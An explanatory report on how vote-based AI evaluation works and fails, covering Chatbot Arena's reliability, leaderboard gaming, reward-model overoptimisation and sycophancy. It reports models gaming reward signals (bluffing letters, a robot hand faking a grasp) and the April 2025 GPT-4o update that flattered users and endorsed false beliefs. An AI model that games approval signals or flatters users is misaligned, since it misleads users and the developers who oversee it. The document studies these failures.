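Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up usually has nothing to compare it with. Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks AI models, has people vote between two answers to the same request without knowing which models wrote them. The votes show fairly consistently which models people prefer. But voters overlook factual errors and tend to favour longer answers, and a developer can raise a model's score without making it more useful. Researchers also use Reddit votes on short stories as labels for good writing, and have checked these labels mainly against other readers' preferences.

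### How the ranking works

Researchers at UC Berkeley opened the site in April 2023. It later became LMArena and is now a company called Arena. Suppose the driver from the earlier example asks the site for a letter appealing against a parking fine. The site picks two models and shows their letters side by side. The driver can keep chatting with both models before voting that one letter is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote.

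In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fit the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes, which accounts for how strong each model's opponents were. The scores are on the same Elo scale as PersuasionArena's, and the leads at the top are small. The scores in this table are for 23 to 29 November 2026 and come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column is calculated from the scores and counts a tie as half a win.

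| Rank | Model | Score | Votes the top model should win against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 51% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 | 52% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 | 52% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 | 1488 | 56% |
| 30 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1482 | 56% |

A user who compared the models in 1st and 30th place would therefore prefer the lower-ranked one's answer almost as often as the other's.

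Chiang and colleagues described the score as a measure of human preference, and said they had concentrated on helpfulness and overlooked safety. The company, Arena, later made broader claims in a 2025 reply to critics. It argued that the site helps developers find their best models, and that any sizeable rise in a score must come from substantial improvements to the model. According to TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*, the ranking influences funding, product launches and publicity.

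News outlets interpret Arena scores differently. IT之家 adds a note that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and do not test absolute ability. 杨 (2026), in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*, reported that Google's models had taken the top three places and so redrawn the "performance landscape" of leading models.

### Agreement with experts

Chiang and colleagues checked the votes by having graduate students judge 160 of the site's comparisons without knowing which models had written the answers. The students looked up facts and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. They agreed with the site's users 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality.

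That range looks less impressive given how lopsided the comparisons were. All of them set GPT-4-Turbo against a clearly weaker model. Against Llama 2 13B, users chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. At those rates, users and the expert would agree in 74.6% of cases even if their choices were otherwise unrelated (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106). The table repeats this calculation for each expert, assuming that the published figures leave out ties.

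| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Expert | Agreement with users | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | First | 72.8% | 74.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | Second | 77.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | First | 73.8% | 67.1% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Second | 83.1% | 70.7% |

Individual votes thus matched an expert's choice only modestly more often than chance would, and in one case no more often. This matters to anyone who wants to use the votes as preference pairs.

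Individual votes can be less reliable when they are combined into a leaderboard, because random mistakes average out. Users and experts all ranked GPT-4-Turbo above both opponents. However, GPT-4-Turbo's 81.2% win rate over Llama 2 13B corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, while only 45 points separated the top 30 models in November 2026. Votes may be accurate enough to identify the better model when the gap is 250 points but not when it is 10.

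The experts generally agreed with each other more often than with users, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of that gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The experts disagreed with each other mostly on prompts with no single right answer. In the parking example, the expert would check the rule each letter cites, while the driver would probably vote for the letter that reads better.

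A second study, *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), examined which tests of a reward model predict how well it will work in training. The researchers trained nine copies of a small Llama model, each with a different reward model, then put the copies on Arena and collected 12,190 votes. The reward models that had best predicted earlier Arena votes tended to produce the copies that users liked most. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers graded each reward model on its weakest type of prompt. However, they had tried several ways of grading, and with nine models a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.29 to 0.96.

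The result is useful to a developer who wants a higher Arena score. But it only checks one measure of approval against another, so it can't show that either measures quality. If drivers overlook a wrong rule in both rounds of voting, the first round will predict the second very well, but the appeals will still fail. Frick and colleagues also tested whether the reward models could recognise correct answers to questions with known solutions. Scores on those tests predicted the later votes less well, which the researchers attributed to correctness and human preference not necessarily aligning.

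### Length and formatting

The same study checks what voters reward by testing a rule that always picks the longer answer. The rule matched 59.8% of Arena votes on hard prompts. The best combination of language models acting as judges matched 68.6%, and five trained reward models did worse than the rule. On the questions with known solutions, the rule scored only 46%.

Length seems to matter less for model rankings than for single votes. When Frick and colleagues used the length rule to rank models on hard prompts, its ranking had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with the ranking from human votes, compared with up to 0.97 for language-model judges.

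Arena's operators reduce the influence of length and formatting through a method they call style control. They add differences in style to the regression that produces the scores:

log-odds that A beats B = (r_A − r_B) + c × (style of A − style of B)

Here r is a model's score before conversion to Elo points, and "style" stands for measures such as length, headings, bold text and lists. c is how strongly each measure affects votes. The regression can estimate c because a model's answers vary in style from one prompt to the next.

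Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, which gives it a lead of about 70 points. A's answers are usually longer, and in the regression, the extra length adds 0.30 to the log-odds of a win. A 60% win rate is a log-odds of 0.41, so everything else contributes 0.11. With style control, A's lead falls to about 18 points, and A would win 53% of votes if both models wrote in the same style.

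This adjustment can remove real differences in quality along with style. If A's parking letters are longer because they include evidence that the driver needs, style control treats part of that advantage as style. It also covers only the features that the operators measure, so it can miss others, such as a confident or flattering tone. Frick and colleagues found that switching to style-controlled scores slightly weakened the link between their vote-prediction tests and later Arena scores but left the correctness tests' link unchanged. This suggests that the vote-prediction tests had partly picked up style.

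### Harsher voters and different tastes

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used Arena to test whether people's standards change in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. They analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. In 14 pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of voters who called both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise also appeared among individual voters whose votes spanned at least a month, so it wasn't just due to new voters with higher standards. It remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

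People rejected more answers over the course of 2024, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend. This is good evidence that comparisons are reliable. It also suggests caution about absolute ratings such as thumbs-up buttons, because an unchanged chatbot could lose approval every month. Chen, Zheng and Zhu show that researchers can mostly correct for this drift by using votes on other unchanged models from the same month. Even stable comparisons can measure quality poorly, though, since voters could overlook the same errors year after year.

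For many requests, no single answer is best. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) examined 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday prompts. Voters had picked a winner in 78.8% of cases, but when two annotators reread a sample of 50, they judged both answers acceptable in more than 92% of them.

Jia and colleagues also had GPT-4o suggest reasons why someone might prefer each answer. The reasons for choosing the winners were no different overall from the reasons for choosing the losers. For example, some voters seemed to want detail and others a short reply. These are a model's guesses about voters who gave no reasons, but they fit the annotators' finding. When the researchers ranked models using a judge told to favour long answers and then one told to favour short answers, the order nearly reversed (a Kendall correlation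 of −0.83, where −1 is a complete reversal). An overall score averages these preferences, so a model near the top may be a poor choice for someone who wants short replies.

### Choosing which model to enter

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena, but people who tried the public model didn't think it was better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality", according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 comparisons involving that version and added the public one to the site.

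Surge AI reports that this version answered a question about the time with several bulleted options, bold text and emojis. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells human evaluation, which gives it a commercial reason to find fault with free votes, so its 52% figure is weaker evidence than the 2024 comparison with experts.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of the year. A developer could try many variants under code names, release the one with the highest score and leave the other scores unpublished. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

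Testing several variants and publishing only the best score raises scores partly through luck. Suppose a developer tests ten variants that voters like equally, so each would score 1400 with unlimited votes. With limited votes, each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above 1400, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1415. In November 2026, 15 points was the difference between fourth place and first.

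If the variants also differ in how much voters like them, again with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combined standard deviation is 14.1 points and the winner's expected score rises to 1422.

| Ten variants differ in | Expected score of the winner | Expected score in a fresh round of voting |
|---|---|---|
| Luck only | 1415 | 1400 |
| Luck and appeal to voters | 1422 | 1411 |

Fresh votes remove the gain from luck, but answers can still win votes by being more appealing without being better. The extra 11 points could come from better answers, or from warmer letters that cite the wrong parking rule as often as before.

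Singh, Nan and colleagues tested the effect by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Their simulation of private testing gave much bigger gains, which they report as about 50 points from 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points from ten in another.

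Arena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, and that the simulated gains depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. It estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said this would fall to zero as new votes came in. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A score based on 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points from luck.

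The reply is convincing about luck, but it treats any lasting gain in score as a real improvement, which is true only if voters prefer better answers. Willison had a different objection. The operators had stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, but he thought this missed the point because companies could still try dozens of models and not disclose the weaker results.

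The site has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026 the site marks the score of a model released after private testing as preliminary until it has enough new votes. A model that appears on the leaderboard before its public release must be identical to the version the developer later releases. Any developer may still test several private variants, subject to capacity, and may withdraw them. These rules should prevent another case like Maverick's and reduce the gain from luck, but they still allow a developer to pick whichever variant appeals most to Arena's voters.

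### Vote rigging

A few votes can matter when scores are this close. Chen, Zheng and Zhu cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues in which removing a handful of votes from such a ranking could change which model came first. Someone could also add votes to promote a model.

Suppose a model has won half of its 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents. A cheat who added 135 wins would raise its win rate from 50% to 52.2% and its rating by about 15 points. The cheat would have to wait for the model to appear and recognise it from its answers, because the site hides its name until after the vote. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that the OpenAI and Google models that appeared most often were in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the most frequent model from the small developer Reka was in 3.3%. At those rates, the cheat would need to go through about 400 comparisons to promote the OpenAI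 or Google model and about 4,100 to promote the Reka model. A program could do that if the site didn't notice.

Chiang and colleagues tried to detect suspicious users by comparing each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tested the method on 25 users who had typed nonsense or sent "hi" over and over, and on 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it caught 13 of the suspicious users and wrongly flagged one normal user. A careful cheat would be harder to catch, because they could vote honestly except when their chosen model appeared.

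### Votes on stories

Creative writing has no answer key, so researchers have used votes to judge it too. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) pairs stories written for the same prompt on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit community where people write fiction in response to prompts, and labels the story with more upvotes as better. The dataset has 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

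Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs more carefully than many researchers who use Reddit votes. Each story needed at least ten upvotes, the gap in upvotes between the two had to be at least 25%, and the winner had to be the later post, as in the Stanford dataset of Reddit answers. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until the winner was the shorter story as often as the longer one.

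The filters improved accuracy. A small reward model trained on the final dataset did better on the test pairs than one trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule, which levelled off at 65% accuracy. A third, trained on about a million pairs with the timing rule but no length balancing, levelled off at 70% and usually scored the longer story higher.

The rules still allow some noisy pairs, such as one in which one story has 14 upvotes and the other has 10. If readers liked both stories equally and saw them equally often, the later one would get at least 14 of the 24 upvotes about a quarter of the time.

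The best reward models that Fein and colleagues trained picked the more upvoted story in 78% of test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without special training, so upvotes on stories are fairly predictable from the text. When the researchers read 50 pairs, they found that the winners often had a twist or a good joke, while the losers tended to be dry or confusing. Those are reasonable signs of an enjoyable story, but a sad, slow story might be just as well written and get fewer upvotes.

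To check the labels, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. A reward model trained on the votes picked the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowdworkers in the United States and Britain compared them. The crowdworkers preferred the story the model had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41% of the time. This margin is small, since the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than two ordinary ones. But the test extended to readers recruited outside Reddit and to AI-written stories, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices matched the crowdworkers' no better than chance.

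Like the check on Arena's votes, this one only compares one group's approval with another's. Fein and colleagues mention research in which expert writers largely agreed when ranking poetry and prose, but they didn't ask experts to judge the Reddit stories. They acknowledge that it is unclear what else upvotes reflect, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on training reward models with written critiques, still uses LitBench as one of its tests and describes it as measuring "creative-writing preferences", which is more accurate than saying it measures writing quality.

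### Arena and other rankings in late 2026

In June, Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena has added measures of factual accuracy and task performance, and an "Alignment Index" meant to show how AI departs from human values in real use.

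Rankings based on different kinds of evidence can disagree. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered Arena's text ranking in seventh place, IT之家 reported. The same month, it was first on the AgentArena Index, which ranks models on tasks they carry out as agents, according to 杨. Gemini 4 Argon was second in the text ranking and eleventh on the agent index. Both rankings could be right, since a model can write answers that people like but be worse at finishing long tasks. But a company that relied on the text votes to choose a model to run its software would be misled.

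Who votes can also change the ranking. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Suppose 80% of voters are hobbyists, who prefer model A to model B by 60% to 40%, while everyone else prefers B by 70% to 30%. A wins with 54% of the vote. But if hobbyists make up only 20% of the people who will use the model, B would win among those people with 64%. A leaderboard could correct this by weighting votes to match the model's users, if it recorded who its voters were.

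Expert voters could catch factual errors that ordinary users miss. TechCrunch reports that Claude led Arena's expert leaderboards for legal and medical uses. A lawyer who reads the parking letters should be more likely than the driver to notice that one cites the wrong rule. But the lawyer would still be predicting from the text which letter will get the fine cancelled. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found that professionals did little better than chance at predicting which political messages would persuade.

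## Why does optimising for approval pull a model away from the construct?

Scores based on votes can be accurate for most of a model's answers but inaccurate for the highest-scoring ones. If a developer trains a model to raise its score, or generates many answers and shows users only the top-scoring one, users may mostly see answers with inaccurate scores.

### Picking the best-scored answer

An answer can win approval because it is good or because it appeals to people for some other reason, such as a confident tone. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes the score as a weighted sum of the two. With the weights from one of the paper's examples, it is:

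score = 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × appeal

In that example, a model gives one of three answers to a prompt. Suppose the prompt is the driver's request for a letter appealing against a parking fine, and a letter's quality is its chance of getting the fine cancelled. The letters are invented, but the numbers come from Gans.

| Letter | How often the model writes it | Quality | Appeal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
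| Sound (cites the right rule) | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Vague (cites no rule) | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bluffing (cites the wrong rule with great confidence) | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Score and quality have a correlation of 0.88 across the model's letters. In a random pair of letters of different kinds, the higher-scoring letter is better 92% of the time. Few of the votes and ratings that researchers have checked against outcomes come close to that.

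Now suppose the developer generates n letters and sends the driver the one with the highest score. The bluffing letter wins if it appears at all, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The vague letter wins only if all n letters are vague, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ. The sound letter wins the rest of the time, with a probability of 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. Multiplying each probability by the letter's quality and adding the results gives:

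expected quality = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ

| Letters generated | Chance of sending the bluffing letter | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Selection helps at first because it removes the vague letters. Quality peaks when selecting from four letters, and with 19 or more the driver would do better with a letter picked at random. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

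Appeal doesn't always do this much damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens if the score is quality plus random noise, and the two are independent and follow bell curves. The expected quality of an answer with a given score is then:

quality above average = score above average × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. A higher score still predicts a better answer, however strict the selection. Quality falls only if something else is wrong, as in Gans's example, where the most appealing letter is also the worst one.

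### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure this effect in real language models, but doing so with people would have required a huge number of judgements. They instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

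They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy in two ways. One was best-of-n, the method in the parking example. The other was reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the model itself to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To compare different amounts of optimisation, they used KL divergence to measure how far the answers had moved from the original model's. KL divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the original to give an answer, and averages this over the new model's answers. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for four samples and 3.6 for 100.

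The gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early gains and b describes how quickly they turn into losses. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples, and the whole gain is lost at d = 4, which takes about 24 million. Reinforcement learning can go much further because each step starts from a model that has already changed. However, it also used more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

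Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterwards.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

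Training a model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits this training, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse.

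The main weakness of Gao and colleagues' experiment, which they acknowledge, is that the gold model's labels were correct by definition. The experiment therefore measures what goes wrong when a reward model predicts its judges imperfectly, but not what goes wrong when the judges are mistaken, such as when drivers vote for a letter that cites the wrong rule.

### When a penalty for change fails

Developers usually try to limit overoptimisation by penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. They maximise:

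average score − KL divergence / k

A larger k means a weaker penalty and stronger optimisation. In theory, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(k × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. In the parking example, average quality rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 as k increases, then falls towards 0.4 as the model shifts to writing only bluffing letters.

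In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their training settings.

The penalty relies on a model having to change a lot to gain a lot. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail when the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than on a bell curve. Suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t³. A model could keep 99% of its answers and replace the other 1% with answers that score above 100. Its average score would rise by about 1.5 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead replaced 0.01% with answers that score above 10,000, the gain would be the same, but the KL divergence would be about 0.002.

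The penalty can therefore shrink towards zero while the gain in score stays the same. If the extreme scores come from errors, average quality barely changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 1.5 points requires a KL divergence of at least about 1.1.

The proof shows that such a model exists, not that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models and mostly found distributions that resembled a bell curve. When they searched for text that would get an extreme score from the larger model, the best they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added 13.35 to the KL divergence while raising the average score by 0.026. The search couldn't cover every possible text, but it suggests that heavy tails were not a serious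 problem for that model. A score based on raw karma might be riskier, since a few posts get enormous totals.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that relaxing the penalty keeps improving quality if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Because Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in Gao's reward models depended on quality.

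Even when scores are right on average, the size of their errors can depend on quality. Suppose judges score very good and very bad letters exactly but make large random errors on middling ones, too high as often as too low. The highest scores then go mostly to middling letters that the judges happened to overrate. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected letters ends up no better than with no selection.

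### How optimisation increases agreement

Sycophancy is a more specific case, because researchers can identify which feature of an answer wins the extra approval. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts in which the user states a false belief. For instance, the driver might say that a fine is void if the ticket misspells the street name. The model can agree or correct the mistake.

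Let p be the share of answers that agree before training. Let m₁ be the average of exp(k × score) among the agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average among the correcting ones. After ideal training with the KL penalty:

new share that agree = p × m₁ / (p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀)

Agreement becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀. The change is small if the original model nearly always corrects the user, because there are few agreeing answers to favour.

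A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect. Cheng and colleagues' ratings of personal advice imply that raters would prefer a sycophantic conversation to a non-sycophantic one about 59% of the time, which is a score gap of 0.36 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose the same gap separates answers that agree with the driver's false belief from answers that don't, and 30% of the original model's answers agree.

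| Optimisation strength (k) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 30% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 94% |

Shapira and colleagues trace the score gap to the preference data. For each pair of answers, one agreeing with the user and one correcting them, they calculate the log-odds that judges prefer the agreeing one, then average across pairs. If the reward model fits the judges' preferences exactly and this average is above zero, agreeing answers score higher on average and weak optimisation increases agreement. If the fit is imperfect, the average has to be far enough above zero to outweigh the reward model's errors.

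Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when their average log-odds of winning is negative. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but the grovelling answer's heavy losses make the average log-odds slightly negative. Very weak optimisation would make agreement a little less common. At k = 1, however, training would already have raised it from 30% to 37%, by dropping the grovelling answers and keeping the more appealing ones. An average over all answers can therefore suggest that agreement will fall when stronger optimisation would raise it.

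Shapira and colleagues tested how often three open reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They added a user's mistaken belief or objection to factual questions, then had a language model write 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

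They then used the reward models to pick the best of n answers from a different language model. As n grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher in the first test, and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. That language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

These tests are better evidence for the mechanism than for the 30% to 40% figure. The agreeing answers came from instructions to be supportive and the corrections from instructions to be accurate, so the two sets may have differed in warmth or length as well as agreement. The largest of the three reward models had 7 billion parameters, and developers often use much larger ones.

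The proposed correction subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

amount to subtract = (1/k) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the driver's case this comes to 0.36, agreement's entire advantage, so training would leave the share of agreeing answers at 30%. Shapira and colleagues proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing any increase in sycophancy. It doesn't reduce the sycophancy the original model had.

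They didn't test the correction, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-n. To use the correction, a developer would need a program that recognises both agreement and false beliefs. The trained model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too, for example by hinting at agreement without stating it.

Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person may share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this either. If they're right, the stronger bias would affect thumbs-up buttons and Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions.

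### What determines how far quality falls

How far a developer can optimise for a signal before answers stop improving depends partly on how much preference data the developer has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. With M comparisons, the improvement in the gold score was roughly proportional to the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever was smaller. Once the KL divergence passes about log M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks making answers worse. Increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 would raise the maximum gain by only about a quarter.

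Approval also has to be linked to quality among the highest-scoring answers, and an overall correlation is weak evidence that it is. If the bluffing letter scored 0.60 instead of 0.64, the correlation between score and quality would rise only from 0.88 to 0.91. But the sound letter would have the highest score, and the average quality of the highest-scoring of 100 letters would rise from 0.47 to 0.90. A developer who plans to use the highest-scoring of 100 answers should therefore check the quality of answers chosen that way, not of typical ones.

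Optimisation can also produce answers that nobody has judged. If the original model wrote the bluffing letter once in 100,000 attempts, a dataset of 500 pairs would almost certainly not include it, and the reward model would have to extrapolate its score from other letters. Gao and colleagues think this kind of extrapolation caused most of the decline in their experiment. In their example, a reward model trained on answers among which the longer ones were better could keep rewarding length well past the point where extra words help. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such failures, describes work in which answers kept getting longer during training and length accounted for much of the apparent improvement.

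A developer can correct some of these guesses by optimising a little, collecting votes on the new answers, retraining the reward model and repeating. If each round is as effective as the first, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting the same total distance d into r rounds raises the final gold score by b × d × log r. But Wang and colleagues report that in practice the benefit shrinks with each round.

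Repeated voting corrects a fault only if the judges can recognise it. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. More feedback from people watching from the same angle would have rewarded the same trick. Drivers who noticed that a letter was too long would vote it down in the next round. But if they couldn't tell that the bluffing letter cited the wrong rule, they would vote for it again, and the developer would find out only by checking which fines had been cancelled.

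## What happened when models were trained on user reactions?

Several companies have trained chatbots on the reactions of real users and published the results. The training generally increased the reactions it targeted. But an update to ChatGPT flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days, and an experimental version of Meta's assistant sometimes answered a greeting with a goodbye. Researchers have also trained models on simulated users, which lets them look for deception without exposing anyone to it.

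### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions three days later, then spent about a day restoring an earlier version.

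OpenAI trains its models through reinforcement learning with several reward signals, each with its own weight. These signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

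Changes that are harmless separately can cause sycophancy together. Suppose the driver with the parking fine insists that a misspelt street name makes it void, and training scores each reply like this:

score = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × thumbs signal

A correction scores 1 point higher than agreement on the primary signal but 2 points lower on the thumbs signal. Agreement scores higher overall once w, the thumbs signal's share of the total weight, exceeds 1/3. If w starts at 0.2 and engineers separately test two changes that each raise it by 0.1, the correction still scores higher in both tests. With both changes, w is 0.4 and the model learns to agree.

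A shorter explanation that OpenAI had published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams similarly concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

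How much the new thumbs signal contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison with a version trained without the signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The new signal arrived with the April update, so it can't have been the sole cause of the sycophancy.

The episode is better evidence about OpenAI's pre-release tests. The update did well in offline evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. Users preferred the update's responses and were more likely to come back daily. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured the same user approval that the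 update had been trained to win.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model felt slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway because the users in the A/B test had liked it. Complaints began right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

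OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. GPT-5, released that August, scored 0.052 on an offline test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. For a further update in October, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and added tests for emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

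Usage was still a target. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Love reactions at Meta

Meta trained a model on "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of its Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply (Han, Chen and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). Users gave this reaction to only about 0.1% of replies, making it rarer than the thumbs-up.

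The researchers chose love reactions partly because these reactions predicted which new users would stay. If the share of a user's first-day replies with a love reaction was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-ups, the figure was 5%.

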